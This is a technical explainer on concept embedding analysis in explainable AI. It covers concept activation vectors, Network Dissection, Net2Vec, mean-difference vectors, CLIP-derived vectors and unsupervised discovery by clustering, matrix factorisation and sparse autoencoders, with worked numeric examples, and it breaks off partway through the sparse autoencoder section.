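# Concept embedding analysis: finding human concepts inside deep networks

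## What is a concept embedding, and what can its analysis show?

Concept embedding analysis is a branch of explainable artificial intelligence, which tries to make the workings of machine-learning systems understandable to people. Its methods link concepts people can name, such as "striped" or "wheel", to vectors or regions inside a deep neural network. Researchers use these links to explain why a network produced a given output and to look for faults, such as a medical classifier relying on the wrong sign of a disease. Most of the methods began with image classifiers, and work on language models came later.

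### Layers, activations and concept vectors

A deep network computes its output in stages called layers. Each layer turns the list of numbers from the layer before it into a new list, and the numbers in that new list are the layer's activations. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) examined two image classifiers. One of them, GoogLeNet, takes in the pixels of a photograph and returns a score for each of its classes, including "zebra". "Striped" is not one of the classes, and no activation is labeled "striped". Still, a zebra is hard to tell from a horse without some measure of its stripes, so it is reasonable to look for one in the layers between the pixels and the scores.

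An analyst picks a layer and cuts the network there. The part up to that layer is called h, and the part after it is called g. A photograph x becomes the activations z = h(x), and g turns z into the class scores. The whole network is f = g∘h, which means "first h, then g". The layer's activations, written as a single long vector, are a point in its latent space, which has one dimension per activation. The choice of layer matters. Kim and colleagues could pick out colours with a simple classifier at any depth, whereas objects and people became easier to pick out in the later layers.

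In *Concept Embedding Analysis*, the review that gave the field a general definition, Schwalbe (2022) defines a concept as any notion that people can describe in natural language and attach as a label to an input or part of one. For images, these include scenes ("rainy"), objects, parts of objects, materials, textures and colours. The concepts of most interest are those missing from the network's output, such as legs for a pedestrian detector. Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees*, define a concept mathematically as a function c that assigns to every possible input a number between 0 (absent) and 1 (present). Some researchers also require a concept to be important for the model's decisions, as in a definition quoted by Lee, Mikriukov and colleagues (2024) in *Concept-Based Explanations in Computer Vision*.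 Under that definition, nobody could find that a network ignores a concept, because an ignored concept would not count as one. Lee and colleagues adopt the language-based definition, which leaves open whether the network uses the concept.

A concept vector v is a direction in latent space that analysts take to represent a concept. To obtain one for "striped", Kim and colleagues run a set of striped images and a set of random images through h, then train a linear classifier to tell the two sets of activations apart. The classifier computes v·z + b, a weighted sum of the activations z plus a constant b, and labels an image "striped" if the result is above zero. This defines a flat boundary in latent space, and v is perpendicular to it. *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (2025) states the convention that v points towards the concept's examples. A small model like this, which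 predicts from activations whether a concept is present, is called a probe. A single vector is the most common form of concept embedding, but a subspace or a region of latent space can also serve as one.

### Whether, how well, how, and with which properties

Schwalbe defines the field by four questions: whether a latent space represents information about a concept, how well, how, and with which properties. To answer the first, an analyst can train a probe on labelled examples and see if it performs well enough. The probe's performance also serves as a measure of how well the concept is represented, using accuracy for yes-or-no concepts, or the overlap between predicted and true regions when the probe marks part of an image. The embedding itself describes how the concept is represented, and comparing embeddings reveals their properties. For example, one would expect a small angle between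 the vectors of two concepts with similar meanings. Schwalbe suggests checking such expectations when engineers inspect a network for safety. She wrote the review at Continental, the car-parts maker, and cites the road-vehicle standard ISO 26262, which treats manual inspection of algorithms as an important safeguard.

Her definition also sets two conditions on the probe. It must be global, meaning that the same probe serves for all inputs, and it must be simple, like a linear model. Simplicity matters because a powerful enough probe could do the recognition itself. The information about the stripes is already in the pixels, and h cannot add to it, so such a probe could find stripes in any layer that has kept that information. *Probing Classifiers* (2021), a review of probes in language research, reports the same worry that complex probes may infer features the network does not use. A linear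 probe has little capacity of its own, so its success suggests that the layers before it have made the property easy to read off.

### The contrast with heatmaps

The better-known way to explain an image classifier is a heatmap, or saliency map, which colours each pixel of an image by its influence on the class score. Many methods compute this influence from the derivative of the score with respect to the pixel. Each heatmap explains only one image. Kim and colleagues give the example of two cat pictures whose heatmaps differ in how brightly they show the ears. To judge how important ears are for the class "cat", a viewer can only look through many pictures and form an impression.

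Heatmaps have another limitation that examining more images would not remove. They show which part of an image influenced a prediction, but not which property of that part mattered. If a heatmap highlights a zebra's flank, the network may have used the stripes, the black-and-white colouring or the texture of the coat, because all of these occupy the same pixels. *Concept-based Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Poeta, Ciravegna and colleagues, 2025) also distinguishes the region that influenced a prediction from what the network detected there. A concept vector starts from the property and applies to every image.

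Kim and colleagues also tested how much people learn from heatmaps. They trained four networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a caption written into each picture. In one training set the caption always named the right class; in the others random words replaced some or all of the captions. To estimate whether each network relied on the image or the caption, the researchers tested it on pictures without captions and checked whether it stayed accurate. They then showed heatmaps from two of the networks to 50 paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk and asked how important the image and the caption had been. The workers identified the more important cue 52% of the time, against 50% for guessing, and were very confident about as often when they were wrong as when they were right. The test covered only two heatmap methods, and the researchers were proposing a rival method. But the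 task ought to have favoured heatmaps, since the caption and object sit in different parts of the picture, and even a perfect heatmap could not separate two properties that share the same pixels.

A heatmap method can also be applied to a concept probe, treating the probe's output for "striped" like a class score and showing which pixels raised it. Schwalbe describes several methods that locate concepts this way.

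### How the methods differ

What the analysis can show depends on whether the user chooses the concepts or an algorithm finds them. In supervised analysis, the user chooses a concept, supplies labelled examples and trains the probe. This works for any concept the user can illustrate, including those absent from the network's training labels, and in one case Kim and colleagues used only 30 pictures per concept from a search engine. However, users learn only about the concepts they thought of. Concept discovery works without labels. ACE, an early discovery method, cuts images into patches and groups those with similar activations, and a person then identifies what each group has in common. The search isn't limited to a list of concepts, but some groups may make no sense to people, as Lee and colleagues note, and somebody still has to name the rest.

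Methods also differ in whether they change the network. Post-hoc methods add an external probe to a trained network and leave the network itself unchanged, so its accuracy stays the same. Other methods build the network around concepts. A concept bottleneck model, for example, first predicts named concepts and then computes its output from those predictions. Poeta and colleagues, who sort the field into nine categories, begin their guide by asking users whether they can modify the model and whether they have annotated concepts.

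In image networks, a concept embedding also depends on how much of a layer the probe receives. The activations of a convolutional layer form a grid that roughly follows the layout of the image, with a stack of numbers (the channels) at each position. Kim and colleagues flatten the whole grid into one vector and get one prediction per image. Net2Vec applies the same small probe at every position and gets a coarse mask that shows where the concept is. With a 7 × 7 grid and 2,048 channels, the concept vector has 100,352 entries if the probe receives the whole grid and 2,048 if it receives one position at a time.

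Schwalbe's last main distinction is the form of the concept model. A linear model divides latent space into two halves, and v is the direction from one towards the other. A clustering model draws a ball around a group of activations, and its "concept vector" is the centre of that ball. The term therefore means a direction in some papers and a location in others, and similarity may be measured by angle in one paper and by distance in another. Other options include small neural networks used as probes, and invertible networks that rearrange a whole latent space so that blocks of dimensions correspond to concepts. These can fit more complicated shapes, but they lose some of the simplicity that the definition requires.

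### What the 2022 review left open, and how the field got there

Schwalbe's review compared more than 30 methods and listed over 15 image datasets with concept labels. It covered image networks, most of them small, and only two methods dealt with a task as complex as object detection. It identified several gaps. Linear probes were unstable, because changing a few training examples can shift their boundary. Discovery methods were scarce and could not guarantee that their concepts would mean anything to people. Nobody knew how to tell whether a list of labelled concepts was complete, or how to keep it free of redundant entries. Dense labels were expensive. Video, audio and text were largely unexplored.

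The idea that a direction can represent a meaning predates these methods and comes from language research. In 2013 Mikolov and colleagues found that one can do arithmetic with the vectors a language model assigns to words, so that "king" minus "man" plus "woman" gives roughly "queen". For image networks, Schwalbe's account begins in 2017 with studies of single filters, each of which produces one channel of a convolutional layer. Olah and colleagues generated pictures that strongly activate a given filter, and Network Dissection matched filters to labelled concepts. Net2Vec and TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors, the method of Kim and colleagues), both presented at conferences in 2018, replaced single filters with vectors across many of them. ACE introduced automatic discovery in 2019, and the first concept bottlenecks date from 2019 and 2020. Sparse autoencoders followed, and with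 their arrival research shifted towards language models. A sparse autoencoder is a network that rewrites each activation vector as a combination of a few vectors from a large learned dictionary. In 2024 Lee and colleagues, including Schwalbe, still described sparse autoencoders as a tool for language models that vision researchers might borrow. Vision researchers have since done so. *ClasSAE* (2026) cites a 2025 paper by Fel and colleagues on extracting concepts from large vision models, and *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction* (2026) cites one by Pach and colleagues on models that combine vision and language. Work on language models has meanwhile grown enough to have its own survey, *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (2025). One project on the survey's reading list extracted millions of features from Llama 3.1 8B.

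### Presence, meaning and use

Suppose an analyst reports that GoogLeNet has a concept of stripes and recognises zebras by it. The report bundles three claims, and each needs its own evidence:

- Presence: the activations contain information from which a simple probe can tell striped images from others.
- Meaning: the vector represents stripes, and not something that tends to accompany them, such as dry grass.
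- Use: the network's zebra score depends on that information.

High probe accuracy is evidence that a layer contains information about a concept, provided that it is measured on new images. In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) trained linear probes on ResNet50, a common image classifier, using 50 images that contained a concept and 50 that did not. For all 148 concepts, a flat boundary separated the training images perfectly, because the layer has far more dimensions than there were images. On held-out images, accuracy averaged 81%, compared with 50% for guessing. Low accuracy is harder to interpret, because the information may be missing or the network may encode it in a way that a linear probe cannot detect.

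The same experiment showed that high accuracy does not establish that a vector represents the intended concept, such as horses, rather than things that resemble it or appear alongside it. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues trained new probes on pictures that lacked the concept but that the original probes had wrongly flagged, using these in place of real examples. The new probes still detected the concept with an average accuracy of 74%. Schnoor, Tiomoko and colleagues (2025) show in *Concept activation vectors* that a concept vector can also depend strongly on the non-concept examples, which analysts pick rather arbitrarily.

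A probe cannot show that the network uses a concept, because use depends on g, the part of the network after the cut, and a probe does not involve g. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal mechanisms of AI models, points out that activations can carry leftovers from earlier processing that no later layer uses. Poeta and colleagues say the main drawback of post-hoc methods is that they cannot guarantee that the model uses the concepts at all. Showing use requires measuring how the output responds to changes in the activations along v. Even then, the result applies to the concept only if v is labeled correctly. If v is labeled "stripes" but tracks dry grass, the zebra score may respond strongly to it, and an analyst who trusts the label will report that the network uses stripes.

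In a concept bottleneck model, the output can depend only on the values in the bottleneck, so there is no separate probe that the model leaves unused. But Schwalbe cites work by Mahinpei and colleagues showing that these values can carry information beyond the concepts they are named after, so their meaning needs checking.

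## How is a vector found for a concept that has labelled examples?

An analyst can derive a vector from labelled examples of a concept in several ways, and the resulting vectors can point in quite different directions. Kim and colleagues use a linear classifier. Other methods match the concept to a single filter, learn a weighted combination of filters, or subtract the average activations of one group of images from those of another.

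### One filter: Network Dissection

A filter's channel, also called its activation map, shows where in the image the filter responds. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, asked which of these maps amount to detectors for things people have words for. They used images in which annotators had marked the pixels belonging to each concept. For filter k and concept c, the procedure has four steps:

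1. Run every image x through the network and record the activation map A_k(x).
2. Find the threshold T_k that only 0.5% of the filter's activations exceed, counting every position in every image.
3. Enlarge each map to the size of the annotators' mask and keep the pixels that reach T_k. These pixels form the filter's mask, M_k(x).
4. Compare M_k(x) with L_c(x), the pixels that annotators labelled as c.

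The comparison uses a score called intersection over union:

IoU(k, c) = Σ |M_k(x) ∩ L_c(x)| / Σ |M_k(x) ∪ L_c(x)|

The bars denote the number of pixels, and both sums run over the images that have labels in the concept's category, such as objects or materials. Suppose the filter marks 100 pixels, the concept covers 300, and 40 pixels belong to both. The union is 360 pixels, and the score is 40/360, or 0.11. Bau and colleagues counted a filter as a detector for c if its score exceeded 0.04. If a filter passed for several concepts, they kept the concept with the highest score. The procedure requires no training and produces a concept vector with a 1 at the chosen filter's position and zeros elsewhere.

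A threshold of 0.04 is low, since two masks of equal size pass it if about 8% of each overlaps the other. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) objects that Bau and colleagues give no reason for the figure. It adds that even in ResNet, the network they rated most interpretable, only about a quarter of the concepts match any filter. Bau and colleagues had already noted that other thresholds change the number of detectors but leave the ranking of networks stable. That is a fair defence of comparing networks, but it gives little support for calling a particular filter a lamp detector. The method itself causes some of the low scores, because a filter's mask covers only about 0.5% of all positions and so must miss most of any concept that fills a large part of many pictures, such as the sky.

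Bau and colleagues also tested whether single filters match concepts better than random directions in latent space do. They took the 256 filters in the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, an early image classifier, and applied a random rotation, which replaces each filter with a mixture of all 256. A rotation loses no information and later layers could undo it, so the network could still classify images exactly as before. But the number of distinct concepts with a detector fell by 80%. This suggests that the filters are better aligned with nameable concepts than random directions are, though the best vector for a given concept may not lie along a single filter.

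### Many filters: Net2Vec

Fong and Vedaldi (2018), in *Net2Vec*, doubted that it does, and began with a counting argument. A layer usually has far fewer filters than there are concepts in a complex scene, so at least some concepts must be spread over several filters. They kept the thresholds of Network Dissection but combined the filters. At each position, filter k adds its weight w_k to a sum if its activation is above T_k, and adds nothing otherwise. The logistic function σ then squeezes the sum into a number between 0 and 1:

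M(x; w) = σ( Σ_k w_k · 1[A_k(x) > T_k] )

Here 1[…] equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. A position counts as part of the concept if M is above ½. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the error at each pixel, and it counts errors on the concept's own pixels more heavily when the concept fills only a small part of the images. The trained weights w are the concept vector. Scenes and textures have no pixel masks, so for these Fong and Vedaldi averaged each filter's activations over the grid and trained on image-level labels.

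Network Dissection is the special case in which all weights but one are zero. The learned combinations did better on average than the best single filters when tested in AlexNet on images held out from training, both at marking a concept's pixels and at telling whether an image contained it. Even for concepts as simple as colours, a combination could do up to four times as well as one filter. Fong and Vedaldi also found that many filters each help to encode several concepts.

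To see how many filters a concept needs, they kept only the filters with the largest weights and retrained. For marking pixels, performance peaked at 8 filters for materials and parts, 16 for objects and 128 for colours. The masks for materials and parts got worse with more filters. For recognising whether an image contained the concept, most categories stopped improving by about 50 filters, and scenes by about 15.

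Researchers kept using the idea after AlexNet became outdated. *Local Concept Embeddings for Analysis of Concept Distributions* (2023) used the 16-filter version of Net2Vec as a baseline. In *CE-FAM*, Kuroki and Yamasaki (2025) found the same limit of single filters on ResNet50, where the filter that best matched a concept varied from one image to the next.

### A classifier's boundary

Kim and colleagues train a classifier to separate the activations of images that contain the concept from those of images that don't, and use the vector perpendicular to its boundary as the concept vector. They don't threshold the activations, and they need only a label for each image, not a mask. Like them, most analysts use a linear support vector machine (SVM), which places the boundary so that the gap between the two groups is as wide as possible. Others use logistic regression, which estimates the probability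 that the concept is present, or ridge regression, which fits the labels +1 and −1 by least squares and penalises large weights.

The choice affects the vector because, in a space this large, many different boundaries separate the training images perfectly. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues point out that logistic regression without a penalty then has no finite best solution, since doubling all the weights of a separating boundary always improves the fit. Only the direction of v is usable, and even that depends on the training algorithm. Stochastic gradient descent moves towards the same boundary as an SVM, while Adam, another common algorithm, reaches a clearly different one. Two analysts with the same images and objective can therefore get different vectors if they use different algorithms.

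### The difference between two averages

The last method needs no classifier. The analyst averages the activations of the concept images to get μ₊, averages those of the other images to get μ₋, and subtracts:

v = μ₊ − μ₋

Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, call this vector the Pattern-CAV. They compute it by predicting each activation from the label with a separate regression, whereas a classifier predicts the label from the activations. The slope of each regression is the covariance of the activation and the label divided by the variance of the label. For a yes-or-no label, this equals the difference between the two group averages. According to Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026), in *α-TCAV*, Martin and Weller were already computing concept vectors this way in 2019. The reasoning comes from brain imaging, where Haufe and colleagues warned in 2014 that a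 classifier's weights mix the signal of interest with unrelated activity.

*FastCAV* (Schmalwasser, Penzel and colleagues, 2025) draws the vector from the average of all images to the average of the concept images. Schnoor and colleagues show that this vector has the same direction as the Pattern-CAV. It is exactly half as long when there are equal numbers of concept and non-concept images.

FastCAV is fast because it only has to add up the activations once. Schmalwasser and colleagues compared it with SVMs on eight image networks, using 60 images of each of 48 texture concepts and 60 random images at a time. FastCAV was 46 times faster on average. In the final layers of ResNet50, with 100,352 activations, one vector took 0.3 seconds instead of 14. In a newer network with over a million activations, it took 6 seconds instead of 252. These savings matter because an analyst may want vectors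 for many concepts and layers, each against many sets of random images. For one of the eight networks, the SVM computation over all layers would have taken more than four days, so the researchers report no result for it. The two kinds of vector detected concepts about equally well, and the FastCAV directions changed less when the random images changed. Accuracy stayed high above 60 examples per concept, the minimum the researchers recommend.

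### Reading a concept and changing it

The classifier and the mean difference answer different questions, and an example with two activations shows how. Let

z₁ = s + d
z₂ = d

where s is the concept, +1 for a striped image and −1 for any other, and d is a disturbance that has nothing to do with stripes. Say that d is the brightness of the photograph, measured so that it averages zero.

Because z₁ − z₂ = s at any brightness, the direction (1, −1) recovers the concept exactly. An SVM will also find this direction, because all striped images lie on the line z₁ − z₂ = 1 and all others on the parallel line z₁ − z₂ = −1, and the widest gap between the two groups is perpendicular to these lines. The second activation contains no information about stripes, but it gets a weight of −1 because it measures the brightness that has to be removed from z₁.

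Striped images average (1, 0) and the others (−1, 0), so the mean difference is (2, 0). This vector detects stripes less accurately than the classifier because it uses only z₁, where stripes and brightness are mixed. If brightness is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2, the sign of z₁ gives the right answer for 69% of images, compared with 100% for the classifier.

But (2, 0) is exactly how the activations change when stripes appear and everything else stays the same. An image without stripes and with brightness 0.5 has activations (−0.5, 0.5). Painting stripes on it would change them to (1.5, 0.5), a step of (2, 0). Suppose the analyst instead adds the classifier's direction, (1, −1), and gets (0.5, −0.5). The classifier now classifies the image as striped, since 0.5 − (−0.5) = 1. But these are the activations of a striped image with brightness −0.5, so the step has also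 darkened the image.

The mistake matters when later layers use the brightness. Suppose a class score equals z₂, so that stripes have no effect on it. A step along (2, 0) correctly leaves the score unchanged, but a step along (1, −1) lowers it by 1, and the analyst would wrongly conclude that stripes lower the class score. Any measure of influence that relies on steps along v, including the TCAV score, can be wrong in the same way.

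Fisher's discriminant, a classical linear classifier, uses the direction Σ⁻¹(μ₊ − μ₋), which is the mean difference multiplied by the inverse of Σ, the covariance of the activations within the groups. Multiplying by Σ⁻¹ corrects the mean difference for variation that several activations share. If the variation is equally strong in all directions, the two methods give the same direction, as Schmalwasser and colleagues note. In the example, suppose brightness has variance σ² and each activation also has a little independent noise with variance ε². Fisher's direction is then proportional to (σ² + ε², −σ²). It matches the mean difference when brightness doesn't vary and approaches (1, −1) as σ² grows relative to ε².

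A classifier's vector also depends on the scale of each activation. Pahde and colleagues show that multiplying an activation by 1,000 shrinks its weight in an unpenalised logistic regression to a thousandth, even though the concept's true effect on that activation grows a thousandfold. Rescaling the activations before training reduces the problem, but the researchers say analysts often skip this step.

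Pahde and colleagues then tested both kinds of concept vector against a measured true direction. They made pairs of images that differed only in the concept by stamping dates on photographs of skin lesions, brightening X-rays of children's hands, and swapping one body part on computer-generated birds. They took the difference between the two images' activation vectors as the true direction, and compared it with the mean difference and the SVM vector in all 13 convolutional layers of VGG16, another image classifier. On all three datasets, the mean difference was closer to the true direction, while the SVM vector was better at separating images with the concept from images without it. The test somewhat favours the mean difference, because it defines the true direction as a difference in activations with and without the concept. However, that is also the difference someone needs in order to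 change a concept without changing anything else.

The researchers then tried to make networks ignore the timestamps by retraining them with a penalty on their sensitivity along v. In VGG16, the share of heatmap relevance that fell on the timestamp dropped from 62% to 26% with the mean difference, but only to 55% with the SVM vector. In ResNet18 and EfficientNet-B0, the share changed by at most three percentage points with either vector. A better direction therefore appears to help with this kind of repair, but not in every network.

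Schmalwasser and colleagues found hardly any difference in detection accuracy between the mean difference and a trained classifier, probably because the samples were small. A classifier can beat the mean difference only by learning which disturbances to cancel, which is hard to do from 120 images in a space of 100,000 dimensions. Fisher's discriminant, which has to estimate all of Σ from those images, reached 72% accuracy on ResNet50, compared with 89% for FastCAV. Another part of the explanation, from Schnoor and colleagues, is that the direction found by ridge regression approaches the mean difference as the penalty grows, so a heavily penalised classifier gives nearly the same direction.

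A classifier is the natural choice for deciding whether an image contains a concept, if there is enough data to train it. The mean difference is safer for changing a concept or estimating how the output would respond to a change. However, the mean difference excludes brightness in the example only because brightness is unrelated to stripes. If the striped images were brighter by an average of δ, the mean difference would be (2 + δ, δ), and a step along it would also change the brightness. Projecting onto the classifier's direction would still give s exactly.

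### Graded concepts

Some properties come in degrees, such as the contrast of an image or the size of the cell nuclei in a tissue sample, and labelling them only "present" or "absent" discards information. Schwalbe describes regression concept vectors, which Graziani and colleagues introduced in 2018 for microscope images of tissue. The analyst measures the property in each image and fits a linear regression that predicts the measurement from the activations. The regression weights form the vector, which points in the direction where the predicted value rises fastest. This vector is suited to reading the concept from the activations. Pahde and colleagues use a regression that predicts the activations from the concept. It would also work with graded labels, although they tested it only on yes-or-no concepts.

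### What the labels cost

All of these methods need somebody to label images, and pixel masks take the most work. To supply masks for Network Dissection, Bau and colleagues merged five existing datasets, which cover scenes, objects, parts, materials and textures, into one called Broden. It contains more than 60,000 images, and *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017) reports a total of 1,197 classes. Each class corresponds to an English word, and a single pixel can have several labels. For example, a pixel labelled "left front cat leg" in one of the original datasets is labelled "cat" and "leg" in Broden, and also "black" if the cat is black.

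| Category | Classes | Average number of images per class |
|---|---|---|
| Scenes | 468 | 38 |
| Objects | 584 | 491 |
| Parts | 234 | 854 |
| Materials | 32 | 1,703 |
| Textures | 47 | 140 |
| Colours | 11 | 59,250 |

The category counts add up to more than 1,197, presumably because some words belong to more than one category. Software assigned the colour labels, so only the other categories needed human annotators.

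Despite this effort, the coverage is uneven. Fong and Vedaldi could use masks for only 682 concepts. The average scene class has 38 images, fewer than the 60 that Schmalwasser and colleagues recommend. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues found 148 object concepts that met their requirements of appearing in at least 150 images and covering at least 1% of the image area. An analyst also can't match a filter to a concept that is missing from Broden, however well the filter detects it. Specialists need concepts that no general dataset includes. For chest X-rays, Schmalwasser and colleagues avoided hand labelling by using software to extract findings from radiologists' written reports. Vectors from both FastCAV and an SVM detected these concepts with about 72% accuracy.

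### Vectors from text

With a vision-language model, researchers can start from a word instead of a set of labelled images. CLIP, the best-known example, has an image encoder and a text encoder, trained on captioned pictures to give an image and a fitting description similar vectors. The text vector for "a photo of stripes" is therefore a concept vector, but it lies in CLIP's latent space, not in that of the network under study.

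Connecting the two spaces requires images but no labels. In the simplest version, the analyst runs the same images through both models and fits a matrix W so that Wz is close to CLIP's image vector for each image. If e is CLIP's text vector for the concept, the concept's score is (Wz)·e = z·(Wᵀe), so v = Wᵀe is a concept vector in the original network. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues cite work by Moayeri and colleagues showing that such linear translation between models often works. Because W predicts CLIP's vectors from the activations, this v, too, is built to read the concept from the activations.

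CLIP can also replace the masks in Network Dissection. CLIP-Dissect scores each image by its similarity to a concept's name, then looks for the filter whose activity across the images best matches those scores. Kuroki and Yamasaki combine many filters instead of selecting one. They train a small neural network to turn a classifier's activations into CLIP image vectors, compare its output with the concept's text vector, and use the gradients of the resulting score to weight the activation maps. Any phrase can serve as a concept, even one not used in training.

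They tested the maps against Broden's masks, with modest results. On ResNet50, 23% of the map's total weight fell inside the right region for objects, compared with 20% for CLIP-Dissect. For parts, the figures were 7% and 6%. Low figures for parts are partly to be expected because small regions are hard to locate, but maps this imprecise give only a rough idea of where the network detects a concept.

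Text-derived vectors can be built without labelled examples because CLIP replaces the human annotator. If CLIP encodes a word incorrectly or cannot recognise a specialist feature, the vector will also be wrong. Finding such errors still takes images that people have labelled. Kuroki and Yamasaki trained without annotations, but they needed the labelled Broden dataset to measure how well their method worked.

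## How are concepts found without labels?

The main methods of concept discovery describe each activation vector using a limited set of patterns, which people name afterwards. The methods differ mostly in how they allow those patterns to be combined.

### Clustering pieces of images

Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations*, introduced ACE, which searches for the concepts of one class at a time. They applied it to 100 classes of Inception-V3, an image classifier. For a class such as "police van", the search has four steps:

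1. Take 50 images of the class and cut each into segments, three times over: into 15, 50 and 80 pieces. Large pieces can capture whole objects, and small ones textures and colours.
2. Resize each segment to the network's input size, fill the area around it with grey, and record the activations at a late layer.
3. Sort the activation vectors into 25 clusters with k-means. This algorithm assigns each vector to the nearest of 25 centres, moves each centre to the average of its members, and repeats until the clusters settle.
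4. Keep the 40 segments nearest to each centre, and drop clusters that are small or whose segments come from only a few images.

Each remaining cluster is a candidate concept, and its centre is the concept vector. For police vans, the clusters included tyres and the police logo.

Step 1 produces about 7,250 segments per class, and step 4 keeps at most 1,000. ACE offers no way to tell how much of the information behind the network's decisions was in the discarded segments. The grey filling is another weakness, since the activations may partly reflect the grey area and the segment's outline. Ghorbani and colleagues also report near-duplicates, such as separate concepts for wavy, calm and shiny ocean in one class. They leave open whether the network represents these surfaces differently or the clusters should be merged.

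*ConEx* (Elisha, Barkan and colleagues, 2026), a recent successor, starts with a list of phrases for each class, such as "yellow beak", and uses a text-prompted segmentation model to mark each phrase in the images. It discards phrases that the model finds in too few images or that cover too little of the object. Each concept's vector is the mean difference between its segments and those of other concepts. To avoid the grey filling, *ConEx* masks the surroundings at every layer of the network. Its concepts come with names, but it can only find concepts that are on the list and that the segmentation model recognises.

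### Activations as sums of concepts

K-means puts each segment in exactly one cluster, although a piece of a photograph often shows several things at once. The alternative is to treat activations as sums. Put the activation vectors of n image patches in the rows of a matrix A, and look for a small number of concept vectors, the rows of a matrix W, such that

A ≈ UW

Each row of U lists how much of each concept one patch contains. Fel, Boutin and colleagues (2023), in *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation*, showed that the main discovery methods all solve this problem. They minimise the squared difference between A and UW, and they differ in what they allow U and W to contain:

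- Clustering: each row of U has a single 1 and is otherwise zero.
- Principal component analysis (PCA): the concept vectors are perpendicular to one another, and the weights can be positive or negative.
- Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF): neither U nor W contains negative numbers.

Consider a layer with three activations and four patches: (2, 0, 1), (4, 0, 2), (0, 3, 0) and (2, 3, 1). Let the concept vector for stripes be (2, 0, 1) and the one for grass (0, 3, 0). Then

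(2, 0, 1) = 1 · stripes + 0 · grass
(4, 0, 2) = 2 · stripes + 0 · grass
(0, 3, 0) = 0 · stripes + 1 · grass
(2, 3, 1) = 1 · stripes + 1 · grass

Two concepts reproduce all four patches exactly. The weights also show that the second patch has twice as much stripe as the first and that the fourth contains both concepts.

K-means with two clusters cannot do this. Its best solution groups the first patch with the second and the third with the fourth, with centres at (3, 0, 1.5) and (1, 3, 0.5). This loses the difference in strength between the two striped patches, and it represents both the plain grass patch and the mixed patch as grass with half-strength stripes. A third cluster could hold the mixed patch, but then every combination of concepts would need its own cluster.

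PCA reproduces the patches with two vectors, whose directions are (2, 1, 1) and (−2, 5, −1) if the average isn't subtracted first. Each mixes stripes with grass, and the plain striped patch becomes 5/6 of the first vector minus 1/6 of the second. PCA chooses its first vector to account for as much of the activations as possible, whether or not that vector represents stripes alone. The second vector also has negative entries, which can't occur in the activations of the many layers that end with ReLU, a function that replaces negative values with zero.

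In this example, NMF finds the directions of the stripes and grass vectors but not their lengths, because doubling a vector and halving its weight gives the same reconstruction. This result depends on the patch of plain grass. Without it, the vectors (2, 0, 1) and (2, 3, 1) reproduce the other three patches just as well, so NMF could return "stripes on grass" instead of "grass". Even a perfect reconstruction therefore does not always determine the concepts.

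The 2023 comparison by Fel and colleagues shows the same trade-offs in real networks. The table below gives their results for the second-to-last layer of ResNet50, averaged over ten classes. The last column measures how much the concept vectors changed when the researchers used different subsets of the images.

| Method | Reconstruction error | Share of weights that are zero | Change between subsets |
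|---|---|---|---|
| Clustering | 0.66 | 95% | 0.08 |
| PCA | 0.54 | 0% | 0.38 |
| NMF | 0.57 | 44% | 0.14 |

PCA reconstructs best, but it uses every concept for every image and its concepts are the least stable. NMF is slightly less accurate, but its weights are easier to read and its vectors change much less.

### ICE and CRAFT

*Invertible Concept-based Explanations for CNN Models with Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors* (Zhang, Madumal and colleagues, 2020) replaced the clustering in ACE with factorisation. Its method, ICE, works without segmenting images. Each position in the grid of the last convolutional layer supplies one row of the matrix A, so a 7 × 7 grid gives 49 rows per image. A concept's weights across the grid form a rough map of where the concept appears.

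ICE's main advance over ACE is that it can reconstruct the network's activations from the concepts. The analyst multiplies U by W, feeds the result to the rest of the network, g, and checks whether the prediction stays the same. Zhang and colleagues did this with ResNet50 for 1,000 classes of everyday images and 200 classes of birds, using between 5 and 50 concepts per class. PCA preserved the predictions best, NMF came close, and clustering did worst. With 30 or more concepts, replacing the activations with their PCA or NMF reconstruction lowered the network's accuracy by only 2–5%. Zhang and colleagues nevertheless preferred NMF to PCA because people found its concepts easier to recognise. Kůr and colleagues later proved that, under a condition on g, a small reconstruction error limits how much of the model's output the concepts leave unexplained.

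*CRAFT* (Fel, Picard and colleagues, 2022) also uses NMF but applies it to rectangular crops of images. Many networks are trained on crops, so this avoids the artefacts of grey filling. The method averages each crop's activations over the grid before factorising them. It selects the images that the network assigns to a class, even wrongly, because a search limited to correct predictions could miss the concepts behind the errors. For a new image, it keeps W fixed and finds the non-negative weights that best reproduce the activations.

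CRAFT also deals with the choice of layer. Near the output, a network tends to merge the different concepts of a class, because by then it only has to separate the classes. If a concept seems to mix several things, the analyst takes the 10% of crops with the highest weight for it and factorises their activations at an earlier layer. This splits the concept into sub-concepts, but a person has to decide which concepts to split.

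### Sparse autoencoders

ICE and CRAFT start a new factorisation for every class. A sparse autoencoder learns one dictionary for all inputs, and it trains on small batches of data like any other neural network, so it can handle hundreds of millions of activation vectors. It has two parts. In the form given in *BehaviorBox* (2025), the encoder computes the weights from the activations z:

u = σ(Ez + c)

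Here E is a matrix, c is a vector of constants, and σ is usually ReLU, which makes all weights zero or positive. The decoder adds up the dictionary vectors in proportion to these weights:

ẑ = u₁v₁ + u₂v₂ + … + u_m v_m + b

The dictionary has m entries, and each entry v_i is a candidate concept vector. Language model researchers usually call an entry a feature or a latent. The vectors can contain negative numbers, unlike in NMF.

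Training adjusts E, c, b and the dictionary to make ẑ resemble z while using few entries at a time. The original way to do both is to minimise

‖z − ẑ‖² + λ(u₁ + u₂ + … + u_m)

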